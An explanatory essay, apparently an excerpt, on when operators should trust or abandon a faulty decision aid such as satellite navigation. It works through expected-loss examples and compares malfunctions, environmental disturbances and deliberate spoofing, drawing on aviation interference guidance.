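Suppose an operator faces 100 cases. An error does 1 unit of harm in 98 of the cases and 100 units in each of the other two, such as a turn in a narrow strait. Getting every case wrong would do 298 units of harm. Without an aid she errs in 20 percent of cases, whatever the stakes, so her expected harm is 0.2 × 298, or 59.6 units. With a malfunctioning aid that errs at random in 10 percent of cases, the expected harm is 29.8 units, so she should keep using it until someone repairs it.

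Suppose an attacker makes the aid wrong in only the two costly cases. The aid is still right 98 percent of the time, far more often than the operator is, but following it costs 200.

An environmental disturbance may call for partial reliance. Suppose a quarter of the cases, with average stakes, occur in bad conditions, where the aid errs 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. If the operator relies on it throughout, the loss is (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.05) × 298, or about 41.0. If she uses it only in good conditions and decides the other cases herself, her error rate of 0.2 replaces the aid's 0.4 and the loss falls to about 26.1.

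### What each cause implies

The cause matters because it helps her estimate the numbers in this calculation. The table gives typical answers to four questions about a fault.

| Question | Malfunction | Environmental disturbance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long will it last? | Until a repair, unless the fault is acute | Until conditions change and the aid recovers | As long as the attacker chooses, plus recovery time |
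| Which cases does it touch? | Those that depend on the broken part | Those in the affected conditions | Those the attacker selects |
| Do backups share it? | Only if they use the same part or program | Often, if they work in the same conditions | Often, if they use the same signal or data |
| Do errors fall where they cost most? | Only by chance | Only if bad conditions and high stakes coincide | Often |

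Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how long the bad conditions last. In the example's bad conditions, the operator reduces her average loss by (0.4 − 0.2) × 2.98, or about 0.6, for each case she decides herself. If changing over and back adds a loss of 3, through lost time and extra mistakes, switching is worthwhile only when the bad conditions cover more than five cases.

A fault may outlast its cause, since a satellite receiver can stay unreliable long after interference stops. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, advises a full reset on the ground after any flight on which crews suspect interference, in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026). According to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), a future standard should require receivers to recover once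 they leave the affected area, but the draft standard will not go out for consultation until 2026 or 2027.

An aid that has become worse may still be the best source available. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model that guessed professions became less accurate on unfamiliar biographies but still beat unaided people. The pretrial model did no better than unaided people on young defendants, so people had reason to follow only the first model.

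The last question in the table distinguishes an attack on the operator from interference meant for someone else. Most satellite interference is not aimed at civil aircraft, so for an airline crew it is more like bad weather than an attack timed for their most dangerous moment.

Even so, errors can fall at dangerous moments without anyone intending it. Controllers in one region beside a conflict zone filed 799 spoofing reports in 2024, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers. Of these, 381 concerned aircraft on the ground or no higher than about 11,000 feet, where crews have less room to correct a mistake. In the worked example, if both costly cases happened to fall in bad conditions, full reliance would lose about 93, more than using no aid, while using the aid only in good conditions would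 lose about 48.

### Backups that fail together

The rule compares the aid with the best alternative, so it gives the wrong answer if the alternative has the same fault. Suppose each of two position sources is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together 0.25 percent of the time. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from an event that affects both sources, they are wrong together about 2.1 percent of the time, more than eight times as often. Adding a third source with the same weakness lowers the figure only to about 2.0 percent, whereas one source that the event cannot affect would help a crew far more.

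Satellite navigation is a hard case because so many other systems use its position or time data. CANSO explains that some radars stamp their data with satellite time, so controllers can lose the radar picture when that time goes wrong. Its guidance also describes a long-term trend towards satellite dependence, even in systems meant to protect against satellite failure. Inertial navigation tracks an aircraft's movements from on-board sensors but may also take satellite inputs, according to ICAO's *Progress of the Procedures for GNSS and Data Link Disruption* (2026). IFALPA adds that false satellite data can override more robust sensors, and that interference now affects systems nobody had recognised as dependent on satellites.

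Help from air traffic control can fail in the same way. A spoofed aircraft may broadcast its false position to controllers. If a controller's screen relies on that broadcast, it will match the cockpit display, but the match won't show that the position is correct, just as it didn't on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty*. A controller with a working radar can see that the position is false. EASA therefore wants controllers to guide aircraft using radar or another validated, independent system.

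Airlines can look for some of these shared weaknesses before take-off. EASA recommends that, before flying into an affected area, they confirm that every backup to satellite navigation works and that any substitute for a broken system doesn't itself need satellites. It allows an exception for one flight to a place where mechanics can make the repair.

An operator can also have reason to keep using a poor aid when the conditions that impair it impair her too. Suppose fog blinds both the sensor and the operator, raising her own error rate from 20 to 50 percent. The aid is wrong 40 percent of the time in that fog, but she would do worse without it. Using the aid only in good conditions would therefore lose about 48.4, compared with 41.0 for using it throughout.

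### An opponent who can predict the operator

The calculation so far treats error rates as independent of what the operator does. That is reasonable for a worn sensor or a storm. Llinas and colleagues contrasted the impartial "state of nature" that a decision maker faces in statistical decision theory with the opponent in game theory, who pursues his own objective. An attacker should be modeled as such an opponent.

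Their 1998 report sketches a two-player model in which a sender transmits information and a receiver acts on it and may reply. Each player has a strategy, a rule for what to do under any given conditions. One player's move can change both the choices open to the other and what those choices are worth. The report analyses this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. It then adds a third party who sits between the players and can listen, add noise, alter messages or pose as the sender.

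In this game, the decision aid is the sender, the operator is the receiver and the attacker is the third party. Llinas and colleagues didn't solve a game of this kind, and they thought most existing game models were too simple to apply directly to information warfare. But their framework suggests that a fixed rule for abandoning an aid is dangerous because the operator has in effect moved first, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose the best response to it.

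Suppose the operator abandons the aid after noticing three errors. The attacker can make it wrong in the two high-stakes cases and then stop, causing a loss of 200. If he instead wants her to abandon the aid, he can cause three obvious errors in ordinary cases. Lowering her limit to two errors would still allow one high-stakes error, and would make it easier for him to get her to abandon the aid.

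A rule based on stakes reduces the damage an attacker can do. If she decides the two high-stakes cases herself and follows the aid in the other 98, her expected loss in the high-stakes cases is 0.2 × 200, or 40. An attacker who can cause only two errors can add just 2 to that. Even if he could corrupt 19 ordinary cases, her expected loss would be 59, slightly less than the 59.6 she would expect to lose by working alone. The Buffalo report similarly concludes that some information is bound to be corrupt and that the question is whether the important items are. She must recognise a high-stakes case before she acts on it, which is easy for a turn in a strait but harder for a medical scan that looks routine.

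Unpredictable checks also help. If the operator compares every fourth reading with the radar, the attacker can avoid detection by corrupting only the readings she skips. Checking a random quarter of the readings instead gives her a 44 percent chance of checking at least one of two false ones.

Llinas and colleagues also point out that two players can each choose well for themselves, given the order of play, and still miss a pair of strategies that would suit both better. This can't happen if one player's gain is always the other's loss, but it may happen when a military unit spoofs drones near an airline route, since neither the unit nor the airline wants an accident. At least during tests, a warning about where and when to expect interference could protect the crew without hindering the unit much, and EASA encourages that kind of coordination.

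### Official procedures for satellite interference

Pilots need procedures they can follow before anyone knows the cause. EASA's current bulletin, from July 2026, notes that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing and that some side effects of one can look like the other, but it still gives separate advice for each. If crews suspect jamming, they should verify their position by other means, confirm that the radio aids for their route and approach are available, and be ready to switch to them. If they suspect spoofing, they should monitor their position against radio aids, compare satellite time with an independent clock, and watch the aircraft's own estimate of its position uncertainty. The airliner near Bacău was off course while its indicated accuracy was high, which is a reason not to rely on that estimate alone.

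The two lists overlap so much that a crew who guessed the wrong kind of interference would still take most of the right steps. This overlap seems deliberate and sensible. Other guidance also puts safe action before diagnosis. IATA wants airlines to have crews check their location with air traffic control before troubleshooting. ICAO's non-binding draft guidance for Asia and the Pacific calls for an initial classification to support operational decisions, with the definitive technical cause left for later. Users can mark an event as confirmed, suspected or under investigation.

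The ICAO draft lists four factors that contingency procedures should take into account: how critical the phase of flight is, how much time the crew has, how complex the airspace is and which conventional aids are available. These fit the expected loss rule well, because the phase of flight affects how much harm an error could do and the conventional aids determine how good the alternative is. The draft does not require anyone to calculate a loss, but following a procedure based on these factors should often lead to the same decision.

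For example, Matt Ryan reports in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* that the US guide favours ground-based approaches for landing, where available, after suspected interference. The rule also supports switching early, because an error close to the ground is dangerous and a radio landing system is usually a good alternative. It might not support switching if the interference also affected the landing equipment, and IFALPA warns that interference can corrupt the aircraft's receiver for that system.

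Some advice allows partial reliance. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing*, part of a manual for its cockpit equipment, lets the pilot switch off the computer-generated view of the terrain and silence nuisance terrain alerts. If the system has no suitable radio beacon in range, the pilot should navigate by other means, such as a heading from a controller. For helicopters, EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) recommends treating every integrity warning as real, adjusting speed and flight path as necessary, and changing to backups or visual navigation. A helicopter can usually slow down for a false warning with little harm. But this advice doesn't help when the system fails without a warning, and visual navigation is a poor backup on a moonless night.

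Terrain warnings show most clearly how the right action depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a warning is genuine, F the cost of climbing for a false one and T the cost of ignoring a real one. The crew should climb when

p > F / (F + T)

If ignoring a real terrain warning is 1,000 times as bad as climbing unnecessarily, pilots should obey even if the chance that the warning is genuine is only about one in 1,000. At cruising height over low ground, that chance is effectively zero, so they can ignore the warning. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response* tells crews at night or in cloud to respond at once and "not delay reaction for diagnosis". By day or in clear conditions, they should take corrective action until the alert stops or they are sure of a safe path. A pilot who can see the ground has a good independent check on the warning, so the chance that it is genuine can quickly fall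 close to zero.

Needless climbs carry risks too. CANSO describes a case from April 2024 in which a ground proximity warning sounded as an aircraft at 1,800 feet was turning to land in good visibility. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without telling the controller, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them. In the region with 799 spoofing reports, controllers counted nine uncoordinated climbs in 2024, and one of them brought two aircraft closer together than the rules allow. F is therefore higher in busy airspace, though still small compared with a crash into a hillside. In February 2026, airlines and controllers still had no common procedure for false terrain warnings, and EASA and EUROCONTROL made creating one a task for that year.

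Switching to the backup is also less attractive when many crews do it at once. In 513 of the 2,653 reports of jamming and spoofing from the same region, crews needed headings from a controller because they could not navigate by themselves. A controller can easily handle one such request, but dozens in an hour could be too many. Over the ocean, an aircraft that loses its satellite-based position reports may need more space around it, which can push it and nearby aircraft to less efficient altitudes. An airline that told crews to abandon satellite navigation at the slightest doubt would therefore burn more fuel, cause more delays and add to controllers' workload.

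### Acting on several possible causes

The operator seldom knows the cause, but she can still apply the expected loss rule by working out the loss from each option under each cause and weighting it by how likely that cause is. Before the ship's officer called nearby craft, the chances (invented for this example) were 90 percent for a malfunction, 9 percent for a disturbance and 1 percent for an attack. After the craft reported the same error, the chances were about 3, 67 and 30 percent. The table applies these chances to the losses in the worked example, assuming that high-loss cases are as likely as any others to occur in good conditions.

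| When she follows the aid | Malfunction | Disturbance | Attack | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.8 | 41.0 | 200 | 32.5 | 88.3 |
| Only in good conditions | 37.3 | 26.1 | 164.9 | 37.5 | 68.1 |
| Only in ordinary cases | 49.8 | 53.5 | 40 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Only in ordinary cases in good conditions | 52.3 | 48.6 | 44.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
| Never | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.6 |

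Before the call, she should follow the aid in every case. After it, she should follow the aid only in ordinary cases in good conditions and decide the rest herself. A disturbance is then by far the most likely cause, but if she treated it as certain, she would follow the aid in every case in good conditions. Her expected loss would be 68.1, more than if she stopped using the aid altogether. Assuming the most likely cause can therefore be a serious mistake when a less likely one would do much more damage.

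Calling gave her about a 2.7 percent chance of hearing that others shared the error, in which case changing her behaviour would prevent about as much harm as 41 ordinary errors cause. The expected benefit is about 1.1 ordinary errors, so the call is worth making if it does less harm than one ordinary error. For an officer with a minute to choose a course, spending half of it on the call may do more harm than that, and she might do better to steer by the radar first and call afterwards.

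The operator can decide whether to rely on the aid without knowing exactly how much an error would cost. Suppose the only possible causes are a malfunction and an attack, and let q be the chance of an attack. In a costly case, the aid's chance of being wrong is 0.1 × (1 − q) + q, and the operator's is 0.2. She should take the decision herself if q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This threshold is the same whether the error would cost 100 or 1,000, because the cost is the same whoever makes the mistake. In ordinary cases she should keep following the aid whatever q is, as long as the attacker leaves those cases alone.

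The chances are harder to estimate, and an operator who has never met an attack may have little idea whether q is 1 percent or 20 percent. With such uncertain estimates, it makes sense to favour an option that is tolerable whatever the cause. Following the aid only in ordinary cases loses at most 53.5 in the table, whereas always following it can lose 200. The cautious option adds 20 to the loss whenever the fault is a malfunction, so it would be wasteful on a ship that has never been near a spoofer.

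### Time pressure and lost practice

Nobody will work through such a table while a warning is sounding, but people can use an aid reasonably well without explicit calculation. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer measured how much participants contributed to decisions made jointly with a classification system, and compared the results with a model of ideal use. The model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did, except that those who were poor at the task relied on the system too little. The task was simple and the setting calm, so this is only weak evidence about how people would use an aid on a ship's bridge at night.

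Doing the calculation in advance is safer. An airline or shipping company can decide which manoeuvres are high-stakes, which backups are independent and how much regional warning justifies making those manoeuvres without the aid. The operator then needs to remember only the resulting rule, for example to make every turn in the strait by radar when there is a current spoofing warning. An attacker can plan around a published rule, which is another reason to base it on the stakes instead of a count of errors.

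Written procedures don't guarantee that crews will act correctly. The pilots of flight 447, for example, never called for the procedure that fitted their situation. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) observes that workload rises quickly when crews have to compare several sources and talk to controllers, and that stress can tempt them to fixate on a technical problem and lose sight of the wider situation.

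Lost practice is the more serious difficulty, because it changes when the operator should stop following the aid. If she has used the aid for years and now errs in 35 percent of cases without it, she should follow it in a costly case until the chance of an attack reaches about 28 percent, instead of 11 percent. The rule still picks the better option, but both options are now bad. Taking the two costly cases herself loses 70, compared with 40 when she was in practice. CANSO similarly worries that controllers may have to fall back on conventional procedures they rarely use.

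Regular practice by hand can add little expected loss if it avoids the dangerous cases. Suppose the operator decides 10 ordinary cases in every 100 herself while the aid is working normally and erring 5 percent of the time. If her own error rate is 20 percent, this adds 1.5 to the expected loss. If the practice stops her error rate from rising to 35 percent, it reduces the expected loss by 30 whenever she has to decide the two dangerous cases alone. The practice therefore lowers the expected loss overall if she has to decide those cases alone in more than one of every 20 such batches.

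However, skill in ordinary cases may not carry over to an emergency. ICAO's draft repeats a recommendation that crews stay proficient in conventional navigation. CANSO calls for frequent tests of whether crews can manage with only the backup network, and whether aircraft and ground systems will let them use it during spoofing. The tests should also include the many warnings that accompany a real failure, which flight 447's co-pilots did not face in their simulator exercise.
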